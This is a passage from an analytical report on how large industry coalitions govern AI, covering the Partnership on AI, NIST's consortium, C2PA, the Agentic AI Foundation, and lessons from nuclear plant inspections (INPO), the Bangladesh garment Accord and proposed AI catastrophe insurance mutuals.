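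The advertisers' case is consistent with this. The Federation represented about 90% of the world's spending on marketing communications, by its own estimate. X therefore had a much better basis for alleging a harmful boycott than it would have had against the same number of small advertisers. Keeping the membership small isn't a complete defence either, because companies left out may complain that the group is excluding rivals.

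Large numbers can still add some legal risk. More members mean more meetings at which someone could mention prices or release plans, and a company may know little about many of the others. Each company's potential liability can also grow, since American courts can hold each participant in an illegal agreement liable for all the damage the agreement caused. If ten companies each caused $10 million of harm, one of them could face a bill of $300 million after the court tripled the damages. A company can reduce this risk by joining a group that only exchanges warnings, has a lawyer at its meetings, and doesn't allow discussion of prices or release dates.

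## What have the largest AI coalitions produced?

A consortium with hundreds of members needs a way to make decisions without consulting all of them every time. *Modes of Network Governance*, a 2008 paper by the management scholars Provan and Kenis, describes three ways to run a network of independent organisations. The members can run it jointly, one member can lead it, or the members can set up a separate body to run it, which may be a single coordinator or an office with a director, staff and board.

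Provan and Kenis expect joint control to work best with fewer than six to eight members. Beyond that, members either neglect important problems or spend too much time coordinating. They expect a separate body to suit the largest networks, because members can deal with its staff instead of with each other. But the number of members is only one of four conditions in their theory.

| | Members jointly | One lead member | Separate body |
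|---|---|---|---|
| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Trust | Widespread among members | Concentrated on the leader | In between |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| Need for shared skills, such as fundraising | Low | Moderate | High |

None of the three forms suits a network with many members who disagree about its goals well. A separate body can manage many members but needs them to agree fairly closely. A lead member can cope with disagreement, but this form suits a smaller group, and the lead may put its own needs first.

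This theory has had little testing. *Modes of network governance revisited*, published fifteen years later by van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, reviewed 184 studies that cited the original article. Only six considered all four conditions, and the review describes the evidence on them as "small and primarily anecdotal". Networks with a leader or a separate body were more often linked to success than jointly run ones, but researchers had also studied them far more often. Of the studies that covered just one of the three forms, 85 examined a network with a leader or separate body and 12 examined a jointly run one. Many of the networks provided health or social care, so the results may not apply to competing AI companies.

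### Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is a separate non-profit with its own staff. Its rules require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the original board had six non-profit directors alongside directors from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. The board approves the strategy and admits new partners, but directors don't decide what individual projects conclude. This limit is meant to stop a company from suppressing a recommendation that would cost it money.

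Companies that join make an annual charitable contribution and officially receive nothing for it. The main corporate funding also comes without conditions on how the staff spend it. But companies supplied 53% of Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025, according to its annual report (Partnership on AI, 2026), so the staff have a reason to avoid losing them.

In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI after about a year. In its letter, Access Now complained that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" and that it had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and saw no prospect that the Partnership's work would match that position.

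Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose its positions case by case, according to where it could have the most effect. As evidence of progress, she said Facebook and Microsoft had entered a deepfake detection contest. She also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name them. Entering a contest doesn't require a company to change its products, so her reply didn't really answer Access Now's complaint.

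Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition technology, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also members of the Partnership, had supported bans on it. The Partnership had more than 100 members by then, but its size doesn't explain this disagreement, since a group containing only Amazon and Access Now would have been just as divided. Broad recruitment did make a common position less likely, because it brought both sides into the organisation. The Partnership could take a stand on some other subjects. It opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial, which was probably easier because its largest funders had less money at stake.

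Partnership on AI's later work has relied more on small groups and voluntary adoption. In 2023 it appointed a policy committee of 19 people from companies, universities, civil society and international organisations. The Partnership's *The AI Community Must Align on Safety* describes the committee as an advisory body whose range of views should produce "constructive disagreement". Since the members only give advice, they don't have to settle their differences before the staff can publish. In the same year, the Partnership published guidance on releasing AI models safely.

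The Partnership on AI's framework for synthetic media covers the responsible creation and sharing of AI-generated images, sound and video. In 2024, 16 organisations, including Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, reported on how they had adopted it, according to the Partnership's timeline. An analysis the following year drew on case studies from 18 supporters. These case studies are better evidence than a list of signatures, but the organisations wrote them about themselves, and those that had done little with the framework had little reason to take part.

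Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* assesses how well 13 model providers inform the public about the effects of their models. Partnership on AI staff reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see whether providers share data on how people use the models, support research on social effects, report incidents and publish user feedback. The leading providers had made significant progress on usage data and moderate progress on the rest. Other providers had made only limited progress on reporting incidents. Their progress on usage data is listed as "limited" in one of the report's two summary tables and "moderate" in the other.

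The published findings don't distinguish partners from other providers, so they can't show whether joining makes a company more open. The Partnership could test this by comparing the two groups over time, as King and Lenox did for chemical companies. Some leading developers, such as Anthropic, aren't on its 2025 list of partners and could serve as a comparison.

In July 2026, the Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, announced a new public record of companies' actions and acknowledged that the field "does not lack principles" but does lack proof. Partnership on AI (2026) plans to open the record in spring 2027. It will start with what organisations choose to submit, so its value will depend on whether the accompanying annual report checks their claims.

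### The AI Safety Institute Consortium

Government policy has affected what NIST's consortium has produced more than the consortium's size has. The consortium is closest, in Provan and Kenis's terms, to a network with one leader. Each member signs a research agreement with NIST, which sets the programme and speaks for the group. Members contribute expertise, data, products or models, and in return work with the agency that develops many of the government's measurement methods.

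More than 600 organisations asked to join NIST's AI safety consortium during a 75-day application period. NIST had admitted over 200 by the launch on 8 February 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Over 200 US AI Firms Join Government's Consortium on Safety*.

Members' statements on joining, collected in NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, show how loosely they agreed on what the consortium was for. The Center for AI Safety wanted to measure and improve the safety of AI systems. Backpack Healthcare was interested in children's mental health, and Altana in a map of the world's supply chains. All of them could support "safe and trustworthy AI" without wanting the same research. None of Provan and Kenis's three forms works well for this combination of many members and mixed goals.

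NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* lists nine areas of promised work, including tests for harmful capabilities, methods for red teaming, ways to authenticate digital content, and guidance on the skills AI workers need. NIST also promised the work would be "open and transparent". Members first met in person in December 2024, ten months after the launch, to review their progress and plan the next year.

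It's hard to say what they had achieved by then. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST hadn't publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This is slightly unfair about the goals, since NIST's website listed the nine areas, but the missing record of results is a serious problem. NIST's AI Safety Institute did publish draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and a revised draft in January 2025. Without the consortium's records, outsiders can't tell how much its members contributed to such documents, or whether NIST would have written the same text without them.

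The Trump administration then changed the consortium's direction. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported concerns that the administration would gut the institute. In early March, NIST sent consortium members a new version of their research agreement. Smith (2025) writes that NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". Biometric Update describes a broader instruction to remove all references to these subjects from members' objectives. The members hadn't voted for the change. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later in 2025, and "safety" was removed from the consortium's name in May 2026.

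The renamed consortium has six task groups. Several continue the earlier work on testing, and NIST has restarted a group on chemical and biological security. None is devoted to authenticating digital content or to workers' skills, two of the nine original areas.

The consortium was exposed to this change of policy because its single leader answers to the president, not because it had many members. A separate body with its own money could have continued the old programme, but it might have attracted fewer members, since working with NIST was a large part of the appeal.

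Members now have less freedom to speak publicly about the consortium. In its July 2026 guidance, NIST gives them a fixed paragraph for describing it and warns that it will "take appropriate action" over statements that go further. A member that wants to publish an opinion article about the work must send NIST the draft for clearance. An agency might reasonably want to stop companies from implying that it endorses their products, but the rule also makes it harder for a dissatisfied member to leave and explain why in public, as Access Now did.

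### C2PA

When Adobe joined NIST's consortium, it offered to share what it had learned from C2PA about authenticating digital content. C2PA has published a detailed standard, but such a standard does little for the public until cameras, editing software and social networks use it.

The standard attaches a signed record to an image, video or sound file. When someone takes a photograph, a compatible camera computes a hash of the image, adds details such as the time, and signs the result with a private key. Editing software can add another signed entry that describes the changes. Anyone who opens the file can then check whether the signatures are valid and whether the content still matches the hash, which reveals edits made without updating the record. But anyone can delete the whole record, and many websites do this automatically when they compress an upload, so a missing record doesn't show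 that an image is fake. A photograph with a valid record can still show a staged scene.

A steering committee of large members, including Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, directs C2PA. Other members can join the technical work. Anyone can use the standard without joining, but membership gives organisations influence over the text. Six organisations founded C2PA in February 2021, and it published the first version of the standard in January 2022, which is quick for a technical standard. It has added many more members since then and has still revised the text several times.

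Independent tests of social networks have been much less encouraging. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches C2PA records, and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and only if they opened the description. The same month, the publication Indicator reported that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had correctly labelled only about 30% of the 516 AI-generated posts it had put on them. Indicator counted any AI label, not just those based on C2PA, which makes the low figure more worrying. Both tests are more than a year old, and the platforms may have improved.

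The signatures can fail too. In September 2025 Nikon withdrew its C2PA certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to put a valid signature on an image it hadn't taken.

The number of members is a poor explanation for the missing labels. Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft owns LinkedIn, so these three steering committee members could have shown the records on their own platforms without anyone else's agreement. They may have held back because labels take engineering work, clutter the screen and can annoy people whose genuine photographs get flagged after a minor edit. A platform also gains little from handling records carefully if most of the files it receives have none. That is partly because the system has too few users, and the problem would shrink as more camera and software makers joined.

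A law could change these incentives. California passed one in October 2025 that set January 2027 as the date from which large platforms must detect provenance records, tell users about them and stop deliberately removing them. If labelling improves sharply after such a law takes effect, that would be further evidence that C2PA's problem was a lack of enforcement rather than too many members.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

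The Agentic AI Foundation has grown faster than the other three bodies, but its main purpose is to make AI agents work with different companies' tools. That makes it better evidence of how a large consortium can function than of what one can do for safety.

The Agentic AI Foundation began with three projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside data and software. Block, a payments company, contributed an agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project. A shared protocol such as MCP reduces duplicated work. If 10 AI applications each need to use 100 tools and every pair needs its own connector, developers must write 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and tool needs only one, for a total of 110.

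The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. It has paid Platinum, Gold and Silver tiers, and an Associate tier for universities, government bodies and non-profits. Eight companies started as Platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the new members the foundation announced up to October 2026 joined at lower tiers. In May these included Stripe at Gold, Atlassian at Silver, and Consumer Reports and the US Army as Associates, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* (2026). Linux Foundation projects commonly give each top-tier member its own board seat, while lower tiers elect a few directors between them. Under that arrangement, hundreds of members can join without making the board much larger.

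The board decides how to spend the foundation's money, which members to recruit and which new projects to accept, but it doesn't write the protocols. Each project kept control of its own technical direction when it joined. Under MCP's rules, maintainer seats belong to individuals, so a company can't buy one, though it can employ someone who earns one. Anthropic, which created the protocol, has employed one of its lead maintainers, who can overrule the others. So a small group makes many of the 300-member foundation's technical decisions, much as 13 chairs and vice-chairs wrote the EU's Code of Practice.

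Companies have clearly adopted MCP, the foundation's best-known product, but the foundation deserves only part of the credit. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all backed it before the foundation existed. Many later members probably joined because it was already popular. They also had little reason to fight over it, because each new user makes a shared protocol more useful to the rest. Safety rules often lack this advantage, because a strict developer can lose customers to a laxer one.

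Some of the foundation's work could still make agents safer. GoDaddy, a Gold member, for example, wants agents on the web to have an identity that others can trace to a real organisation. This could help people identify who is responsible when an agent does harm, but so far it is one member's aim and doesn't bind the others.

### Should members that pay more have more votes?

Membership tiers let a large consortium keep a small board. Suppose a consortium has 300 members. Eight companies in the top tier each appoint a director, and the other 292 members elect four between them. The 12 directors can discuss a proposal in detail and vote on it the same day. The top tier also provides reliable funding. Companies might not pay for a seat if small members who joined later could outvote them on the budget.

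Tiers also help organisations that couldn't afford an equal share of the costs. A university can attend meetings and comment on drafts without paying what Google pays. If everyone paid the same, the consortium would have to choose between a low fee that raised little money and a high one that kept most members out.

This structure gives members very unequal influence. In the example, each top-tier company has one of the 12 votes, or 8.3%. The other 292 members share four votes, an average of 0.11% each, so one top-tier company has as much voting power as 73 of them. The split can be lopsided even if votes should be proportional to dues. If the eight top-tier companies pay $300,000 each and the others pay $10,000 each, the lower tier provides 55% of the budget but gets a third of the votes.

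How much this matters depends on what the board decides. If it chooses which software project to support, the largest users may well make a choice that suits everybody. But if it sets safety tests, the companies with the most votes may be the ones that would have to delay a product if they failed. Even in good faith, they may prefer tests they expect to pass. Smaller members can leave in protest, but the consortium loses little funding when they do, while a top-tier company that threatens to leave puts a large part of the budget at risk.

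The Partnership on AI shows that a small board doesn't have to give the most votes to the largest funders. Its original board also had 12 seats, but half went to non-profit organisations, whatever they paid. But these directors can slow down decisions without bearing the consequences, and Access Now's experience suggests that seats alone don't make companies change their behaviour. A safety consortium could combine the two approaches by letting the largest funders control the budget while independent experts decide what the tests measure and whether a company has passed. Companies would have to agree to this before they knew their results, because those that expected to fail would have the strongest reason to object.

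## Which large safety coalitions have worked, and why?

The utilities that run America's nuclear plants have had a joint safety body since 1979. They fund it and their chief executives sit on its board, but its inspectors rate each plant's performance. A much larger coalition, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, got about 200 clothing companies to accept binding arbitration over safety in their suppliers' factories. Both coalitions have a better record than Responsible Care, whose members mostly judged themselves, but both also had advantages that AI developers so far lack.

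### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission said the nuclear industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence", and that December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the US government's Oil Spill Commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. The commission's *Changing Business as Usual* gives one of the fullest descriptions of how INPO's inspections worked at the time.

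INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came for that one inspection from other companies' plants. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where they watched operators at work and in a simulator. Writing up the findings and reviewing them with INPO's president took another week or two.

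INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, most others got a 2, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. INPO showed the results only to chief executives and site managers. Every November, its president met privately with the 26 utility chief executives and told them every site's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain why immediately. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 and didn't mention the others.

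A poor grade also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the plant owners jointly own, could see the grades and charged lower premiums to the best plants. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show NEIL how it would replace the inspections. INPO also met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

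INPO's members don't have to agree on every rule. In slides from 2011, Wallace explains that companies help develop the standards but INPO makes the decision. The utilities oversee a body that has authority over them, which the NRC calls an unusual step. INPO's workload depends more on the number of sites than on the number of members. Inspecting 66 sites every two years takes 33 visits a year, whether 26 or 50 companies own them.

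INPO is expensive to run. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor, and it paid salaries comparable to the industry's so that its inspectors knew as much as the people they were inspecting. In January 2026 it had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). It now also monitors plant data between visits. Almost 70% of stations are in the category that needs the least attention, and INPO wants to raise that to 90% by 2030.

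### Peach Bottom

INPO's most famous success, at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, came after more than two years of failure. Philadelphia Electric ran the plant, which had two working reactors. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described what happened in a 12-page letter, which Philadelphia Electric's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

After inspecting Peach Bottom in December 1984, INPO told the company's two top executives that performance was declining. A year later it gave the plant a 5, a grade that triggers a shutdown, according to the Oil Spill Commission. But the plant kept running for almost 15 months after INPO discussed that inspection with the company's executives. The next inspection, in October 1986, raised the grade to a 4.

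The company had meanwhile hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers complained to managers about the operators' conduct, and when nothing improved, they went to the NRC. The NRC confirmed that operators had slept on duty and at times left the control room area unattended (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). It ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. Witnesses later told the company's investigators about video games, paper-ball fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

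The Oil Spill Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. Pate's letter credits the engineers, even though he had every reason to claim the credit for INPO if he could. INPO's influence is much clearer in what came next. At the company's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the plant's recovery. The company submitted a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel, and its executives continued to blame the operators. In September 1987 INPO inspected the plant again and gave it another rating of 5.

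Pate then wrote to a committee of the company's board on 11 January 1988. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and argued that moving the same managers into new jobs would solve little. He also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. He made this request openly and the company complied, although *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes it as a leak to the regulator. John Austin, the president who had forwarded the letter, resigned on 3 February, according to testimony by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). A new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, later briefed the NRC on plans to restart the plant.

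The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the regulator's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. At INPO's 2010 rates, $250 million would pay for two reactors' membership for more than a century.

Peer pressure alone didn't fix the problems at Peach Bottom. The company's executives could tolerate a bad grade as long as few people knew about it, and the plant's neighbors didn't know. INPO's criticism began to threaten the executives after the NRC closed the plant and the board was looking for someone to blame. Secret grades can still be useful, because a plant has less reason to hide its faults from inspectors who won't publish them, but someone who sees the grades must be able to act on them.

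### How much safer did the plants become?

The industry's record improved greatly. The figures below come from *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998), a summary by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, and from the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. Radiation exposure is the combined dose of everyone who works at a reactor, measured in man-rem.

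| Indicator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns, all reactors | Over 500 (1985) | About 50 (2007) |
| Radiation exposure per boiling water reactor | 859 man-rem (1980) | 184 man-rem (1997) |
| Radiation exposure per pressurised water reactor | 417 man-rem (1980) | 124 man-rem (1997) |
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 54% (1980) | 70% (1997) |

US nuclear plants' output rose to almost 91% of the maximum by 2010, according to *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012), although its figures may use a slightly different definition. The country has also had no nuclear accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979.

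It's hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every US nuclear utility belongs to it, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for chemical plants. The regulator, the NRC, also made reforms at the same time, which it says included better emergency preparation, more analysis of plants' performance and more attention to human error. More than 40 new plants also opened after 1980, which may have improved the averages.

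Profit is another possible cause. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared how safety changed at these reactors and at the others, and found that it improved after the sales. Hausman explains in an article for LSE (2014) that independent producers lose income whenever a plant is idle, whereas regulated prices had often let utilities recover their costs from customers. INPO inspected both kinds of plant, so its work can't easily account for the difference between them. But most of the sales came after 1998, and the table shows large improvements before then.

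Taylor and Wolak call INPO "a major factor". Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier that the utilities' teams "deserve the bulk of the credit". Both can be right, because inspectors can find a fault but the plant's staff have to fix it. The best evidence that INPO helped comes from individual cases. In its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had dealt with a safety problem, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. We can't determine from industry-wide trends how much it did beyond that.

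The Union of Concerned Scientists has complained that INPO inspected some plants with too little scepticism, and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

### Two answers to Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The clothing companies that bought from Bangladesh formed two bodies in response. The Accord came into force in May with 43 brands, according to IndustriALL, one of the two global union federations that signed it. It grew to over 180 companies according to the Garment Supply Chain Governance Project's *Interim Report* (2019), or 220 brands according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety had almost 30 members, mostly from the United States, including Walmart, Gap and Target.

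A committee of seven ran the Accord, so the 200 companies didn't have to negotiate every decision. The committee had three members from the brands, three from the unions and a neutral chair appointed by the International Labour Organization, according to Partners for Dignity and Rights (2020). Brands had to disclose which factories they used. Independent engineers inspected the buildings, and the Accord published their findings and the repair plans. The engineers found more than 122,000 safety violations across the programme's roughly 1,600 factories, or about 76 per factory.

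The agreement was a contract that the unions could enforce. A complaint against a brand went first to the committee, and either side could then appeal to binding arbitration in The Hague, as the law firm Pogust Goodhead (2021) explains. In 2016 the two union federations brought cases against two brands for allegedly failing to get suppliers' factories repaired on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, and their names stayed confidential. Two cases are not many for such a large group, but they made the threat believable. The unions also had a reason to sue, whereas in a body made up only of companies, each might prefer to leave that unpleasant job to another member.

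The Accord's size probably helped it to put pressure on factories. Both bodies told their members to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. Suppose a factory expects future profits of $\pi$, a share $s$ of which comes from members' orders, and repairs cost $R$. It makes the repairs if

$$s\pi > R$$

Suppose the factory expects $1 million in profits and the repairs cost $250,000. If members place 10% of its orders, losing them would cost $100,000, and the owner won't repair the building. If they place 60%, losing them would cost $600,000, and the owner will. Each new member brand that buys from the factory increases the members' share of orders, $s$, so a larger coalition can enforce its rules more effectively.

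The threat doesn't help if the owner can't afford repairs. *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2017) found that repairs would cost far more than anyone had committed, and that neither the Accord nor the Alliance firmly obliged brands to pay. The Accord's brands had promised to ensure that enough money was available, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, but that can mean helping a factory borrow it. The Alliance offered access to low-cost loans, according to Just Style.

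### Did the larger body do better?

The smaller body reported a slightly higher repair rate, but the two rates are too close and too different in origin to settle the question.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 43 at first, later about 200 | Almost 30 |
| Factories | Roughly 1,600 | More than 600 |
| Unions | Signed the contract and had three of seven committee seats | Did not sign the agreement |
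| Faults fixed by late 2018 | Close to 90% of those from the first inspections | 93% |
| Disputes with brands | Binding arbitration, which unions used twice | No arbitration that unions could start |
| After 2018 | New binding agreements | Closed; members hired a local company to monitor factories |

In its final report, the Alliance said that 428 factories had finished all their repairs and that it had dropped 178 for making too little progress, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018). Dropping factories that are behind on repairs can raise the average repair rate. Suppose a body starts with 600 equal factories and drops 178 that have fixed only 40% of their faults. If the remaining 422 have fixed 93%, it can report a rate of 93%, although the rate for all 600 is 77%. Workers in the dropped factories may be no safer than before. The Accord also cut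 off factories, so both bodies' reported rates could overstate their progress.

An overall rate also counts a missing exit sign the same as a weak column. Hepburn used the Accord's data to show that about half of its structural problems remained unsolved as the original June 2018 deadline approached, and many of those repairs were more than two years late. This is a serious failing because the programme was set up after a building collapsed. Just Style reported in 2019 that the Accord marked a factory as behind schedule if a single repair was late, so some of its other figures make delays look worse than they were.

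Outsiders could find these problems because the Accord published so much. Critics of the Alliance complained that one of its progress reports lacked transparency and specific details, according to the International Business Times' *Bangladesh Garment Factories*. The Alliance also did useful work beyond repairs. It trained nearly 1.6 million workers for fire emergencies and had safety committees running in 181 factories, according to its final report, as cited in Fibre2Fashion's *93% remediation in Alliance-affiliated factories complete*.

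Researchers broadly agree that conditions improved. Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, found few lasting gains for Bangladeshi garment workers except in building safety, where he called the gains dramatic and credited them largely to the Accord's binding obligations. He also criticised the long delays, which new factories made worse as they joined. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights concluded in 2018 that safety overall had improved and credited both bodies. In the Garment Supply Chain Governance Project's *Interim Report* (2018), workers also reported better conditions.

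These studies can't isolate the effect of size. The Accord had more members than the Alliance, but it also had unions, a stronger contract and different factories. The studies show that about 200 companies can run a demanding programme without becoming noticeably less effective than 30. The Accord has also lasted longer. By January 2024, 102 companies had signed the latest agreement for Bangladesh, and others were still joining, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*.

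IndustriALL now gives a repair rate of 81%, after more than 48,000 inspections. New factories have joined, and the International Accord's *Bangladesh Factories* notes a change in how it calculates progress from January 2026, so the rate doesn't necessarily mean that factories have become more dangerous since 2018.

### Would the same approach work for AI?

INPO and the Accord each began within a year of a disaster. AI has had security breaches and other accidents, but none has frightened its leading companies into accepting inspections by their rivals.

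A disaster also has to threaten companies that didn't cause it. After Three Mile Island, the head of Detroit Edison told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak explain why this was true of nuclear power but not of banking. A country can get electricity from other sources, so one accident could close every nuclear plant. But it can't do without banks, so large banks can expect the government to protect their industry even after a crisis they helped cause.

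AI could resemble either of them. Trout expects a catastrophe to damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did, and he thinks developers have too little reason to prevent one because their rivals would share the damage. But he notes that governments increasingly treat AI as essential to the economy and national security. A developer that expects a rescue has less to fear from a rival's accident and might even gain customers from it.

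AI developers would also be harder to inspect. American nuclear plants are at fixed sites and use a small number of known designs. Garment factories are even easier to inspect, since an engineer can measure a column. A data centre is also a fixed site, but most of the danger comes from the model, which the developer can copy to another site or replace within months. An inspection every two years would miss several generations of models. Inspectors would need continuous access to test results and to records of how a company uses its models internally. They would also need an agreed standard for how to run an AI developer well, and nuclear operators had decades to work out theirs.

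An AI safety body would have difficulty using inspectors from rival companies. Two utilities in different states could lend each other staff without losing customers, but an engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things worth a great deal of money. According to the Oil and Gas Journal's *The spill report*, the oil industry raised the same objection to copying INPO and also feared antitrust lawsuits. INPO now faces the problem too. Place told Gallier that companies developing new reactors want to protect their designs, so INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements before it talks to some of them. An AI body could rely more on permanent inspectors and less on rivals' staff, but it would have to match frontier developers' pay.

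Competition needn't rule out inspections. Half of America's reactors now belong to companies that sell power in competitive markets, and these companies still accept visits from each other's staff. However, they compete on price, and learning how a rival trains its operators doesn't help them much with that.

Both bodies also had someone outside the industry who could force a company to act. The NRC can close a plant, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration. When a regulator leaves oversight to the companies, even a small group can fail. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let a handful of large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged the housing market.

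The United States has no AI regulator that can take away a developer's licence, but a contract like the Accord's might be a partial substitute. Large business customers could act as the brands did and agree to stop buying from a developer that refuses inspections or ignores the results. A counterpart to the unions, such as a consumer group or a government, would need the right to take these customers to arbitration if they broke that promise. Switching developers would be much harder than switching garment factories, because there are only a few frontier developers and a customer may have built its products around one of them. A joint refusal to buy could also bring an antitrust lawsuit.

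### The Frontier Model Forum and shared insurance

Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum as a possible "germ" of an INPO for AI, but thinks it has "a very long way to go". INPO's 2010 budget was $3.8 million per utility, more than seven times the Forum's 2025 revenue per member. Unlike INPO, the Forum doesn't inspect its members on site or grade them in front of each other. Size isn't the obstacle, since the Forum has only six members.

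Trout proposes a law requiring developers to buy insurance for catastrophic accidents, which ordinary policies often exclude. Ideally, developers would insure each other through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as NEIL is. The law would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owned. Because the mutual would have to pay for a disaster at any member, it would have good reason to inspect them all and to fund safety research that they could share. Government approval could also protect this cooperation from antitrust claims. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, which did not fund the research.

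Members' incentive to invest in safety would depend heavily on how the mutual sets its premiums. Suppose a disaster would cost the insurer $10 billion, and one developer can reduce its own annual chance of causing it by 0.1 percentage points with a safeguard that costs $5 million a year. The safeguard would save the mutual an expected $10 million a year. If all members pay the same premium, Olson's free-riding problem returns, because the developer gets back only about $1.7 million a year in a mutual with six members and $385,000 in one with 26. It would lose money on the safeguard in either case. But if the mutual cuts that developer's own premium by the full $10 million, the safeguard is worth buying at either size. NEIL partly does this by charging the best plants lower premiums, which depend on INPO's grades. An AI mutual would need inspections as good as INPO's before it could price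 the risk.

The insurer would also face dangers with no history. Trout accepts that insurers are poor at pricing risks nobody has identified, though he doubts any other institution is better. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more. The insurer couldn't pay for all the harm in that case, so its main value would be in preventing the accident.

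The nuclear record partly supports the idea, but it also shows that insurance isn't enough. Before Three Mile Island, operators already had liability insurance from an insurer that wasn't a mutual. Since 1975 the law has also required every operator to contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than that insurance covers. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues that this shared liability drove the utilities to create INPO. But they had that liability for four years without creating anything similar. They owed nothing until an accident happened, and until 1979 most of them probably didn't expect one. An AI mutual that collected premiums every year, and raised them after a bad inspection, would give developers a reason to fix faults before anyone got hurt.

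## Should a few leading companies start alone and admit others later?

INPO covers every American nuclear utility, but the AI standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would start with far fewer of the companies it might eventually need to cover. Starting small makes it easier to agree on a strict rule, but other developers need a reason to accept it later. Brokers accept FINRA's rules because most of them can't legally do business otherwise, and no such law yet supports the three companies' plan.

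### When should a club stop admitting members?

James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) offers a theory of the best size for a group that shares a good, such as a swimming pool, and can keep everyone else out. Each new member reduces the others' share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. The club should stop growing when the added crowding from one more member would offset the others' savings.

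Suppose a consortium's testing laboratory costs $F$ a year, which $n$ members split equally. Each member also costs every member $c$ in delays, leaks and longer meetings. The total for each is

$$\frac{F}{n} + cn$$

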